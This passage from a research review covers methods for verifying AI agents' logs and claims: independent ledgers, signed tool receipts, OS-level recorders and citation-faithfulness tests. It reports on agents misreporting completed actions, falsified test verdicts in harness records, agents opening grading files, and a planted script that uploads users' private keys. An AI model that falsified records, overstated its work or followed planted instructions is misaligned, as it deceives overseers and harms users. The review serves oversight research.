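The records are useful for diagnosis. With them, the examiners named the fault in 74 to 91% of runs, and Claude did equally well without the benchmark files. The strictest grader passed only 49 to 72%, but the order of the examiners stayed the same. Reconstruction was much less complete. In the median run, the examiners recovered only a third to two-fifths of the agent's edits and commands on the relevant files, though they invented none.

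All three overrated their evidence, by 18 points for Claude, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. Claude was also the agent in these runs, so its smaller gap might reflect familiarity with its own writing. On the GPT-5.5 runs, its gap was 30 points. The labels are somewhat generous because "corroborated" includes output that only the harness recorded. Human annotators agreed with the program on 82 of 100 sampled quotations. In seven of the disagreements, the annotators chose "narration" where the program had chosen "corroborated", and the reverse happened once.

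Five human annotators also tried to identify the fault in one run of each task. Their majority answer was right in 11 of the 14 runs, but only 41 of the 70 individual answers were right. More than half of their citations (56%) pointed to the final code changes, which the harness had not written. The annotators may have relied more on outside evidence than the models did, but they cited evidence only for the fault, while the models' figures also cover reconstructing the steps.

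Dai and colleagues then tested whether readers notice false records. They altered 115 copies of records from the Claude runs, deleting an entry in 46, rewriting one in 28 and adding one in 41. Readers judged the altered and unaltered copies separately. For the human figures, three annotators from a pool of twenty judged each copy, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged | Deletions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Additions flagged |
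|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini also flagged 42% of the unaltered copies, so its 85% detection rate overstates how well it distinguished altered records from unaltered ones. Some of these false alarms occurred because the benchmark replaced repeated text with placeholders, which raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points. DeepSeek flagged deletions about as often as it flagged unaltered records, so its verdicts were almost useless for detecting missing entries.

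These rates would make the models poor tools for an auditor. If 10 records in an archive of 1,000 were false and the same rates applied, Claude would flag about five of them along with about 50 sound records. Gemini would flag eight or nine of them along with more than 400 sound records.

Dai and colleagues refined the alterations until Claude, shown the original and altered copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. This made the alterations harder for Claude in particular to detect. But some of them changed a test's verdict from "failed" to "passed" and left the error report below it, which a careful forger would have removed.

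Asking directly about honesty helped Claude detect one kind of falsehood. Claude and DeepSeek read the 28 false aider records and some honest ones, and were asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude objected to all 14 records with the invented paragraph and identified the paragraph each time. When an earlier prompt asked only what happened, Claude quoted that paragraph as the agent's report in all 14. But it objected to only 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, and to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to 11 of the 14 honest records. A test result can look suspicious when no test output appears beside it, but a deleted reply may leave nothing suspicious in the record.

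### How the second writer works

Dai and colleagues propose that a second log writer record the harness's calls to the model and its actions on its surroundings, since no harness can avoid either. A program then compares this record with the harness's own.

1. At the model boundary, all traffic between the harness and the model passes through a proxy, which stores every request and every reply. The requests include the tool outputs that the harness sends back.
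2. At the environment boundary, the sandbox logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Dai and colleagues later added each process's exit code, a number that tells the operating system whether the process succeeded.
3. A separate program copies the harness's record while the harness is writing it, so that any later edit shows.
4. These entries go into an append-only, hash-chained database outside the harness, which Dai and colleagues call the ledger. A public service timestamps the latest entry.
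5. After the run, a program divides the harness's record into units. A unit is one text from the model, the inputs of one tool call, or one tool output.
6. The program compares the two accounts in both directions. The *query* looks for units in the ledger that are missing from the harness's record, which are omissions. The *reverse check* looks for units in the harness's record that are missing from the ledger, which are additions or rewrites.

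In the aider experiment, the reverse check found the invented paragraph because the ledger contained the model's last reply but no such text after it. The query found the missing replies because the proxy had stored them. Neither comparison requires a reader's judgement.

Each harness stores its record in its own format, so each needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to divide the record into units. Most formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately wrote without sending it to the model. One exemption covers outputs that cline shortened before sending. It makes sense for catching forgery, but an auditor who wants to know how much of a contract the model received should switch it off.

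### What the two checks found

| Test | Altered records reported | Clean records the reverse check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writes false records as it runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Edited copies from the Claude runs | 98 of 115 | Not comparable |
| Edited copies from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| Edited copies from the GPT-5.5 runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
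| Edited copies from later GPT-5.5 runs on cline and opencode | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The test on the Claude runs favoured the checks, because Dai and colleagues had developed the rules using those records and could discount anything the checks also reported in the unaltered original. Even so, the checks missed 17 alterations, 15 of them in SWE-agent's format, where only the query ran.

An auditor has no original to compare with, so the checks on the DeepSeek runs used one copy at a time. They flagged 38 of 43 additions, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 deletions. The false alarms are harder to assess because Dai and colleagues widened an exemption after seeing the results. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of those alarms concerned the last tool output of a run, which the harness saves but never sends to the model.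 Dai and colleagues had foreseen this for one harness, and extending the exemption to two others helped bring the count down to one.

Dai and colleagues committed the rules and exemptions to their repository before any of the GPT-5.5 runs. The checks then reported 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The query reported omissions in 15 of those 84, but these were calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To rule out the possibility that the rules were too lax to flag anything, they also compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, and the reverse check flagged every one.

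The zero is the cleanest result in the study, but it came after the rules had had two rounds of runs to settle. Someone who applies the method to an unfamiliar harness will probably get a result closer to the 37 at first. Scoring can also go wrong, as it did in the later opencode runs, where the script that Dai and colleagues had registered found only 3 of 8 deletions because it misread the exported database. The 52 of 56 in the table uses a corrected reading, which finds all 8. In an adversarial test, a model found a weakness in the original checks, and a repaired version withstood a second round.

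Giving the ledger to the examiners did much less. Their verdicts on the fault barely changed, and the share of their quotations from text the harness had not written rose by 5 to 12 percentage points. The share that counted as corroborated, which was the preregistered outcome, rose by 5 points for Claude and fell slightly for the other two. Many of the passages they quoted from the ledger were the agent's own words. The proxy can confirm that the model wrote "all tests pass", but this doesn't show that the tests passed. Deployers gain little from giving a reviewer two long logs instead of one unless a program compares them.

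### What the second writer depends on

The method assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. Nothing enforced this in the Claude runs. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues gave the two writers separate database accounts and confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy. None of the 84 runs made an outside connection. The isolation and the proxy added a median delay of about a millisecond per call.

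A harness can also send the same false output to the model and to its record. In 14 mini-SWE-agent runs, Dai and colleagues installed a patch that replaced a failing test's output with passing output before the model or the record received it. The patch found a failing result to replace in 11 runs, and in each the proxy logged the false output because the harness had sent it. The environment log held the true exit code of the test process. Comparing that code with the record exposed all 11 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

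The agent repaired the fault anyway in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Claude concluded correctly from the harness's record that the fault remained, but reversed that conclusion when it also received the ledger. Two cases are weak evidence, but a false line could plausibly gain credibility by appearing in two logs.

Guarding against the operator is harder, because the method trusts whoever runs the harness and the second writer. Dai and colleagues ran both themselves, but a client may have to treat the whole firm as the audited party, as the March email case showed. The model provider keeps its own copies of the calls, which can be compared with the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs within a day, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For the later cline and opencode runs, the provider returned copies of only 72% and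 74% of the calls, respectively. Those also matched, but the remaining calls could not be checked against an outside copy. A client would presumably also need the operator's help to retrieve the provider's copies, since the calls belong to the operator's account.

Some of the method's blind spots come from where it records. A run's last tool output never returns to the model, so the proxy doesn't record it, and the environment log holds only the exit code of the process that produced it. One of the two alterations the method missed in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs changed "failed" to "passed" in the last output. The reverse check also ignores the prompts in a record because no second writer confirms them.

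The ledger's size depends on how the harness saves its work. The ledger needs to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, but the version that Dai and colleagues ran took up 2.78 times as much because SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept every version.

For an agent that reads documents, the most serious gap is that the environment log records processes and file changes but not reads. Between 40 and 66% of the steps the examiners listed were reads or reasoning, which the environment log could not confirm. The proxy's log would show what text the harness gave the model as the content of `supplier-07.pdf`, but not whether that text came from the file. If the harness substituted another text, the same false content would appear in both its own record and the proxy's log, and no exit code would reveal the substitution.

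The study also covers only five coding harnesses, tasks of at most seven minutes and a single operator, and Dai and colleagues planted almost all the falsehoods in it. They registered their plans in detail and published the predictions that failed. In the later experiments, 45 of 59 predictions held as written. The results are good evidence that the comparison works on records like these, but they provide little evidence about how often operators falsify records, or how well the method would work for an agent that runs for days across many outside services.

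### Recorders at the level of the operating system

Some logs look independent but are not written independently. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a framework for testing agents that stores the complete context and every request the harness sends to the model provider. Researchers can see exactly what text the harness sent to the model, which would expose the kind of shortening cline performed. But TRACE collects this data through an extension attached to the harness, so it offers weaker protection against a harness that misreports. Similarly, agents cannot manipulate the logs in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, but the test framework that runs the agents also writes those logs.

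In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents in small virtual machines and logged every process's requests to the operating system to start a program, open a file or connect to a host. This log includes the reads that Dai and colleagues' environment log leaves out, and it also records what happens inside a single tool call. In one run, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its trace contained one action, a piece of code that looked up seven titles, but the system log recorded 35 connections from that code to the reference database Crossref.

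The difference matters more when the script is hostile. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a planted script that uploads the user's private keys and then performs the check the agent expected. The trace has one entry, for a command that finished successfully, while the system log shows the program opening a private key and then connecting to an unfamiliar host. The trace is accurate but omits the upload, because the harness records one entry per tool call, however much happens inside it.

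In tests of AgentSpy's recorder with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, the agent carried out the harmful action 18 times in 25 runs with planted instructions. AgentSpy's rules raised an alert in 14 of those 18 cases and raised none in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. All four misses involved a script that added a malicious destination to a project's settings without sending anything there. The recorder can log such a change, but no rule treated it as a violation.

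In a separate test, Bühler and colleagues selected 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the benchmark's tests. Two assessors reviewed AgentSpy's reports and flagged 16 for activity unrelated to the task. In six of those, all with the same DeepSeek model, the agent had opened the files used for grading. The assessors flagged 15 combinations because the agent had reached the result without using some or all of the guidance supplied for the task. These figures measure what a test of the final result misses. Bühler and colleagues don't report how much of this activity an ordinary trace would have shown, so the figures can't be treated as an error rate for traces.

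They found no significant slowdown, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one. Like Dai and colleagues, they used coding tasks, and all their results come from one harness.

Other systems, including *AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026), observe agents from the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight intercepts the encrypted traffic between agent and model as well as requests to the operating system. Dai and colleagues regard it as the closest forerunner of their second writer. They add a comparison with the harness's own record, which gives an auditor a list of where the two accounts differ.

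If an agent claims "I checked all 12 supplier contracts", a recorder like AgentSpy could confirm that the agent opened twelve files on a local disk. It would not show how much of each file the agent read, because it logs file openings but omits most of the frequent operations that follow. If the contracts were in an online repository, AgentSpy's summary would show only connections to the repository's host, not which contracts the agent fetched.

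## Experiments on whether the answer matches the trace

An agent can misreport even an accurate log. The procurement agent claimed to have checked all 12 contracts, although its log shows that one read was truncated and another failed. Anyone who compared the claim with the log would notice, but few clients will read 12 entries for every answer, so researchers have written software to make the comparison. Their experiments mostly assume that the log is true, so the software does not replace a second writer of the log.

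### Receipts that a program can check

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system in which the harness writes a signed receipt for every tool call. The motivating example is an assistant that reports "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". The user has to trust that the assistant searched the mailbox, that the search returned three emails, and that they concern the deadline, which the model may only have inferred. A receipt for the search would contain these fields:

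| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier, which the model can cite |
| `tool_name` | The tool, such as `email_search` |
| `input_hash` | A hash of the inputs |
| `output_hash` | A hash of the raw output |
| `result_count` | The number of results, here 3 |
| `facts` | Values taken from the output, such as the sender and subject |
| `timestamp_ms`, `duration_ms` | When the call ran and how long it took |
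| `signature` | A code computed from some of these fields and a secret key |

For each tool, a programmer decides in advance which values count as facts, and ordinary code extracts them without a model's judgement. A run then goes through six stages:

1. The user makes a request.
2. The harness runs the tool and writes the receipt.
3. The harness sends the model the request, the raw output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key. It also tells the model to label each factual claim in its answer.
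4. The model writes the answer and a list that gives each claim a type and the receipt it rests on.
5. A program checks each claim by the rule for its type.
6. The user sees the answer with trust levels, which run from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

Basu takes the claim types from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge.

| Claim type | Example | What the program checks |
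|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The signature is valid, and the count and facts match |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | The emails behind the inference exist |
| Comparison | "Alice writes more often than Bob" | The comparison is valid |
| External source | "Rates will rise, according to Reuters" | The agent fetched a page from that source |
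| Absence | "No emails matched" | The tool returned no results |
| Ungrounded | A claim with no tool evidence | Nothing; the program flags it |

The account of stage 5 has a rule for every type except comparisons. The rules work best when a tool returns tidy fields. A tool that reads contracts returns prose, with no field for renewal, so "three renew automatically" would count as an inference. The program would confirm that the agent had read some contracts and label the claim accordingly. The label would be accurate, but the client still wouldn't know whether the claim is true. Absence claims are riskier. "Contract 7 has no renewal clause" could pass if the agent searched the first 30 pages for "renewal" and found nothing, even if a clause on page 41 has the contract continue "for successive terms".

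Some agents browse the web through software that the harness cannot observe, so there are no receipts for their intermediate steps. For these agents, NabaOS fetches every cited page and flags the citation if the page does not exist or its content differs from the claim. The extra checks take 200 to 500 milliseconds. A citation passes if the page exists and supports the claim, even if the agent never opened the page, so re-fetching does not verify the agent's work.

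### How many planted errors NabaOS detected

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated scenarios, with simulated tool outputs, in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Basu added an error to each of 1,200 correct answers, 200 for each of six kinds of error, and left the other 600 answers unchanged. One comparison method was a classifier that used only features of the answer, such as the number of claims it made.

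| Injected error | NabaOS detected | Classifier detected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS also raised false alarms on only 4% of the clean answers, against 10% for the classifier, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer.

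Basu's detection rates are slightly inconsistent. The overall rate is given as 91%, but the rates for the six equally common kinds of error average 87.2%, and the rates for the four equally common languages average 90.8%. Both averages should cover the same 1,200 errors, so they should be equal. It is also unclear why the system missed almost 6% of the invented calls, since Basu describes that check as a deterministic lookup of an identifier that does not exist.

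A larger concern is that the injected errors may be easier to catch than real ones, since several change a value the receipt has a field for, such as a count. Basu concedes that real errors may differ from injected ones and that a subtly misleading paraphrase might get through. The system also depends on models supplying the requested labels, which they did in 85 to 92% of answers. The program treats an answer without labels as entirely ungrounded.

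Claims marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, but the tools were simulated and their output was nearly always right, so this figure doesn't show how often real sources are wrong. Claims marked "Ungrounded" were still correct 71.2% of the time. The label describes the recorded basis for a claim, and a claim without one may well be true.

### Whom the signature convinces

Basu prints the signature as

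`HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, SECRET_KEY)`

An HMAC is a hash computed from a message and a secret key. The paper's formula leaves out `result_count` and `facts`, the two fields that the program compares with the model's claims. Someone with access to stored receipts could therefore change a count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature, although Basu states otherwise. The released code may sign fields that the printed formula omits. If it doesn't, an auditor can still detect the change by recomputing the count from the raw output, if someone kept that output and it matches the signed hash.

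The second weakness, which comes with any shared key, is that anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one. This hardly matters when a company wants to catch its own model inventing tool calls, because the model never sees the key. But a client needs the key to check a receipt, and a client with the key could also have forged it, so the receipt is weak evidence in court.

Model providers' existing signatures on tool calls have a similar limit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they run, these signatures let the provider confirm that a call is unaltered but do not let third parties verify where it came from. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) deliberately makes each proof verifiable by only one named auditor. This prevents a compromised agent from seeking out a lenient auditor, but it also means that the auditor cannot pass the proof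 on as evidence.

Public-key signatures avoid the problem because checking one doesn't require the secret key. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) keeps the secret key in a proxy, a separate process between the agent and its tool servers. The proxy distinguishes calls that succeeded, calls the tool reported as failed, calls the server rejected before running them, and calls during which the server crashed. It keeps receipts for all of them, including rejected calls, the kind SWE-agent dropped from its record. The operator still runs the proxy, so a client who distrusts the operator gets less assurance than the cryptography alone might suggest.

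### False alarms in live runs

Maxwell's software uses a small language model to find sentences claiming that the agent completed an action, so the agent's model doesn't have to label its claims. A program then looks for a receipt showing that the same kind of action succeeded on the same file, address or other target. This is meant to catch agents that claim to have sent or saved something when the call failed. A claim about reading, like "I checked all 12 supplier contracts", may pass unchecked.

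On a fixed benchmark of 250 answers, the software caught 97% of the unfounded claims and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound answers. Maxwell then had two open models use tools through the proxy and made some of the calls fail. Of the 60 resulting answers, 26 contained an unfounded claim, and the software caught 25 of them. It also flagged 13 of the 34 sound answers, or 38%. Six of those false alarms involved tools whose names it did not recognise. The other seven involved honest reports of failure of the form "attempted X, but failed".

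Without the receipts, the false-alarm rate was 71%, so matching claims to receipts clearly helped. A general-purpose language model that saw the list of executed calls was about as accurate as Maxwell's software on the live answers, but slower. A high false-alarm rate is tolerable for Maxwell's purpose, because a false alarm only makes the agent rewrite its answer, but it would be a serious problem in an audit. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained an unfounded claim, the live rates would give about 48 correct flags and more than 360 false ones.

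Sixty answers is a small sample, but performance fell from the benchmark to live runs. That is a reason to expect a similar drop for NabaOS, which Basu tested only on simulations.

### Binding a claim to its source and its run

A receipt for a call shows that the agent fetched a file, but it doesn't connect a sentence in the answer to a passage in that file. Suppose a report cites clause 14.2 of `supplier-04.pdf`, and a log shows that the agent opened this file. The report and the log can both be authentic even if the log comes from Monday's run and the report from Tuesday's, after someone had replaced the file. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this a transplant in *Actions with Receipts* and design a receipt that makes it visible.

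Their receipt ties together the exact claim, the exact passage, the version of the source and the run that produced the claim. It does so with one hash, the joint commitment:

`D_joint = SHA-256(tag ‖ D_exec ‖ h_c ‖ ρ_c ‖ H_R ‖ H_m)`

The sign ‖ means that the parts follow one another in a single string. The parts are:

- `tag`, a fixed text that keeps these hashes distinct from hashes made for other purposes
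- `D_exec`, a hash of everything the run recorded, in order, up to and including the answer
- `h_c`, a hash of the claim's text
- `ρ_c`, the claim's position, which gives the recorded event and the characters where it begins and ends
- `H_R`, a hash of the list of cited passages, each with its document, position, quotation and own hash
- `H_m`, a hash of the manifest, which identifies the run and the versions of its sources

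A verifier rebuilds each part from the stored files and recomputes the hash. If someone attaches the receipt to another claim, another run or a newer contract, at least one part changes, so the hashes no longer match.

Hu and colleagues tested this with ten kinds of substitution, 128 of each. The verifier detected 1,275 of the 1,280 and wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts. The five misses are odd, because a comparison of exact hashes should leave none. The more useful result is how badly ordinary record-keeping did when a claim came from somewhere else:

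| What the firm stores | Transplanted claims detected |
|---|---|
| Citations only | 11% |
| Trace only | 3% |
| Citations and trace, separately | 18% |
| Citations and trace with a shared run number | 23% |
| Joint commitment | 99% |

Many deployers presumably have something like the third or fourth arrangement. A shared run number detected 95% of swaps between runs, but it does not link a particular sentence to a particular passage.

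Hu and colleagues designed the attacks to match the properties that the receipt protects, so the high detection rate mainly confirms that the receipt works as intended. A receipt takes up only 1,876 bytes, adds about 17% to storage and takes less than a millisecond to create and check. The joint commitment is a hash without a signature, so anyone who controls all the files can recompute it. Hu and colleagues state that they assume a trustworthy recorder.

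### An intact receipt for an unsupported claim

The verifier reports separately whether the claim, passage, run and version belong together (integrity) and whether the passage justifies the claim (support). Hu and colleagues distinguish the two because an intact receipt can cite a passage that contradicts its claim. In an early test, the verifier rejected all 144 receipts with alterations such as changed hashes, quotations or event orders, but accepted all 16 in which the claim shared enough words with the passage without following from it.

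They then measured whether the passage supported the claim in 384 claim-passage pairs. Two people labelled each pair without seeing the software's verdict, and a third settled disagreements. The reported rates imply that half of the claims were supported.

| Check | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt is intact | 94% | 1% |
| Claim and passage share enough words | 32% | 11% |
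| Shared words plus a conflict guard | 7% | 15% |
| Separate model trained to judge entailment | 15% | 13% |
| General language model as judge | 12% | 11% |

The first row shows that an intact receipt is weak evidence that a claim is supported. The second check passes a claim when at least half of its words appear in the passage. "The agreement renews automatically" would pass against "This agreement shall not renew automatically" because two of the claim's four words match.

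The conflict guard also requires that all numbers, names and dates in the claim occur in the passage, and that the two texts not contain opposite members of a listed pair, such as "before" and "after". Fifteen of the 23 listed pairs are colours and none concerns renewal, so a firm that deals in contracts would have to write its own list. Hu and colleagues tested the guard on kinds of wording they had kept out of its development. It accepted 9% of unsupported claims and rejected 16% of supported ones, which is a good result for a set of fixed rules.

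A further experiment tested keeping receipts and checking support separately. In otherwise identical runs, 28.8% of the agents' unsupported claims were accepted both with and without receipts. Adding the conflict guard without receipts reduced this to 9.1%. Checking what the passages contained improved the answers, while receipts let an auditor find the right passage afterwards.

### When the verifier declines to answer

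Deployers also make claims about many runs, for instance that a new safeguard made their agent safer. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, ask which records must be kept to settle such a claim. They call evidence sufficient if, whenever two runs would leave the same records, the claim is true for both or false for both. This turns Zhao's same-records lemma into a rule about what to store. They also require coverage, meaning that the operator signs a list of all planned runs beforehand so that missing runs can be detected.

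The verifier used stored data to recalculate prices, profits and benefits to buyers for 1,392 historical records from a simulated hotel market, in which scripted or AI sellers made offers to buyers. Its results matched every record. For 600 records with scripted sellers, it could replay the whole transaction. For the other 792, which came from experiments with language models, it started from the recorded offers, because a model might produce different text if asked again.

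It then judged six groups of records on four criteria: whether the sellers had the intended incentives, whether the compared groups differed only in the treatment, whether the results were stable, and whether the accounts were complete. Of the 24 judgments, 11 were "pass", 12 were "inconclusive" and one was "invalid". The invalid comparison had used different offer formats in its two groups.

The verifier abstained in ten cases because nobody had specified a test for the criterion when planning the experiment, and in the other two because the data were too noisy. In one group of records, a guardrail improved results by an estimated 37.6 points, a figure a deployer could easily have published, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3.

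Missing records are another reason to abstain. In a new experiment, Zhu and Chang committed to 30 transactions in advance. When they withheld one final receipt, the verdicts on coverage and complete accounting became inconclusive. When they withheld the buyers' private data, coverage still passed, but the verifier left all the economic claims unconfirmed and did not use the operator's reported totals instead.

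Zhu and Chang considered 12 claims. Generic signed receipts were enough to settle none of them, individual receipts with the private data opened settled six, and the full design settled all 12. The last result follows from the design, because they chose the fields to suit those claims. The result for generic receipts is more useful to a deployer who assumes that signing every entry will be enough.

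The evidence for the verifier's accuracy is weaker. The verifier reproduced five verdicts from Zhu and Chang's own earlier audit and handled 11 faults they had designed. In a follow-up that departed from their planned protocol, they gave a language model the written specification and asked it to predict the verdicts on those faults. It matched the verifier on only 3 of 11. An outside auditor might also read the rules differently.

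### Receipts from the tool's side

The receipts described so far come from software that the operator controls. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) instead has the service that receives the agent's call sign the receipt. For example, when an agent requests a contract from a repository, the repository carries out the request and writes a receipt listing the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The repository encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and adds it to a public append-only log. The operator doesn't have the repository's key, so it cannot forge a receipt.

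This is close to the second writer that Zhao's theory calls for, and it takes little computation. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. But services have to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and acknowledges that services have no reason yet to issue receipts.

Some gaps would remain even if receipts were widely adopted. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and a service can collude with the operator. The public log might also return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check.

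*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a way to avoid the adoption problem. A third party, called a notary, takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent and a website but does not see the contents. The agent's side can later prove what the website returned, and the website doesn't have to change anything. The proof holds only if the notary and the website behave correctly and keep their keys secret.

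### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof can show that a particular model computed a particular output, but producing it is still slow. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of AI agents and blockchains, reports that zkLLM needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters on a text of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Another system took 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, proving an answer of 200 tokens would take more than eight hours.

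Basu argues that faster proofs would not solve the client's problem, because a model can hallucinate even when its computation is correct. The proof would, however, expose an operator who had secretly substituted a cheaper model, which is useful to some clients.

Proving a condition about some data is more practical. With the method in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), a supplier's agent might prove that the supplier's insurance exceeds a required minimum without disclosing the amount. A compromised agent could still write false prose, but it could not produce a valid proof of a false condition. The log stores a hash of the proof, not the sensitive value. The proof covers only the data that the agent committed to, so it would still be valid if the insurance figure came from a lapsed policy.

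### A true record of a bad source

None of these methods establishes that the source is right. NabaOS issues a valid receipt for a wrong database entry, and Basu warns that an attacker who controls a tool could produce "Fully Verified" misinformation. In Maxwell's design, a server that falsely reports success leads to a correctly signed false receipt. Zhu and Chang's system does not cover whether the underlying data is true.

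Hu and colleagues measured how much bad sources affect an agent. They gave agents outdated documents, passages the agents had no permission to use, sources that contradicted each other, and documents or tool outputs with planted instructions. They compared an agent that had no receipts with an agent that had receipts, used the conflict guard, and stopped searching once it found supporting evidence.

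| Outcome | Without receipts | With receipts, stopping rule and guard |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on undisturbed tasks | 74% | 74% |
| Succeeded on disturbed tasks | 40% | 81% |
| Resisted planted instructions | 44% | 91% |
| Resolved conflicts between sources | 52% | 89% |
| Rejected outdated documents | Not measured | 99% |
| Rejected passages without permission | Not measured | 99% |

The agent without receipts failed to resist planted instructions in more than half of the cases, although it did as well as the agent with receipts on clean tasks. Either agent's log would show ordinary reads. An agent that only attached a receipt to its final answer resisted 63% of the planted instructions, so more than half of the improvement in resistance depended on other measures.

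The verifier rejected 189 of 190 outdated documents, but it had a record of the current version of each, and a document counted as outdated if its hash differed from that version's. If the parties replaced `supplier-04.pdf` two years ago and nobody updated the repository, comparing hashes would not reveal that the old file is outdated.

Comparing several sources helps only if they are independent. News sites often reprint the same agency report, so three copies of a rumour can look like three confirmations. Maxwell built a filter that groups such copies by their shared sequences of words. It detected every group when edits affected about 15% of the text, 40% of the groups at about 30%, and none at about 45%. Anyone who wants to plant a false claim can rewrite it that much for each site, and every page the agent then fetches will have an authentic receipt.

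### Checking the outcome instead

A client could check the result instead of the log, for example by looking for renewal clauses in the contracts or asking the recipient whether an email arrived. For agents that leave no receipts, Basu's NabaOS automates some checks of this kind. It can repeat a calculation, test whether dates are plausible, and consult an independent source. If the agent reports that a share closed at $150 and another data service gives $148.50, the system flags the difference. Basu reports a detection rate only for invented web addresses, so the value of the other checks is unknown.

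The runs by Hu and colleagues show why an agent's result needs its own check. With the full set of measures, 99.8% of the runs passed both replay tests, but the agent completed only 73% of its tasks. In the first test, the verifier rechecked the stored files, which took about a millisecond. In the second, it ran the agent again and compared the traces, which took about 17 seconds. An agent that repeats its mistake will reproduce its trace, so it can still pass the second test.

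Checking outcomes has blind spots of its own, such as the unrelated activity that Bühler and colleagues found in runs that had passed every test. The two approaches reveal different errors in the contract example:

| Error | Comparing the answer with the log | Checking the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claims 12 reads, but one failed | Reveals it, if the log is complete | Misses it if the list of renewals happens to be right |
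| The agent misreads a clause | Reveals it only if someone also checks support | Reveals it |
| The agent reads a superseded contract | Misses it, unless someone recorded the newer version | Reveals it, if the checker has the newer version |
| The agent misquotes a web page that has since changed | Reveals it, if the log kept the text | May be unable to tell |

Outcome checks get closer to what the client cares about, but the time they take depends on the claim. A reviewer can confirm the three renewals the agent found by reading three clauses, but confirming that there are no others requires going through the other nine contracts, which is most of the work the client wanted the agent to do. The log cannot establish that there are no other renewals, but it can reduce the reviewer's work. It shows that the agent received only part of one contract and none of another, so a reviewer with limited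 time should start with those two.

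## Experiments on whether the model used the sources it read

Suppose the procurement agent answers "Contract 4 renews automatically" and cites clause 14.2 of `supplier-04.pdf`. The log shows that the agent received the full text of the file, and clause 14.2 does provide for automatic renewal. The file could still have had no influence on the answer. Many supplier contracts renew automatically, so the model could have guessed and then picked a clause that fitted.

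Researchers test whether a source affected a model's answer by changing what the model reads and running it again. Most have studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a simpler setup than an agent, in which software fetches a few passages and the model answers from them with citations.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the model received the document and the document causally affected the statement.

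A model can produce a correct but unfaithful citation by post-rationalization, which means answering from memory (what it learned in training) and then attaching a source that seems to fit. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model receives one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. Citing the first document is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from that document. If the model answered from memory and cited the document because it agreed, the citation is post-rationalized. If the model cited the nightlife document because it mentions Berlin, a reader could catch the mistake. But a reader couldn't tell the faithful citation from the post-rationalized one, because the two answers would be identical.

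Some systems write an answer and then search for sources to attach. Wallat and colleagues classify these citations as unfaithful by design. A log can show when this happened, because the search appears after the answer. When the model received the documents first, as the procurement agent did, the order of events doesn't show whether it used them.

### Planting a statement in another document

Adding irrelevant text to the model's sources should not change a faithful citation. Wallat and colleagues turned this into a test:

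1. Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for RAG, answers a question from five documents and cites them. The questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer.
2. The researchers take a cited statement from the answer, usually a fragment such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to another document.
3. The model answers the question again, with the altered document among its sources.
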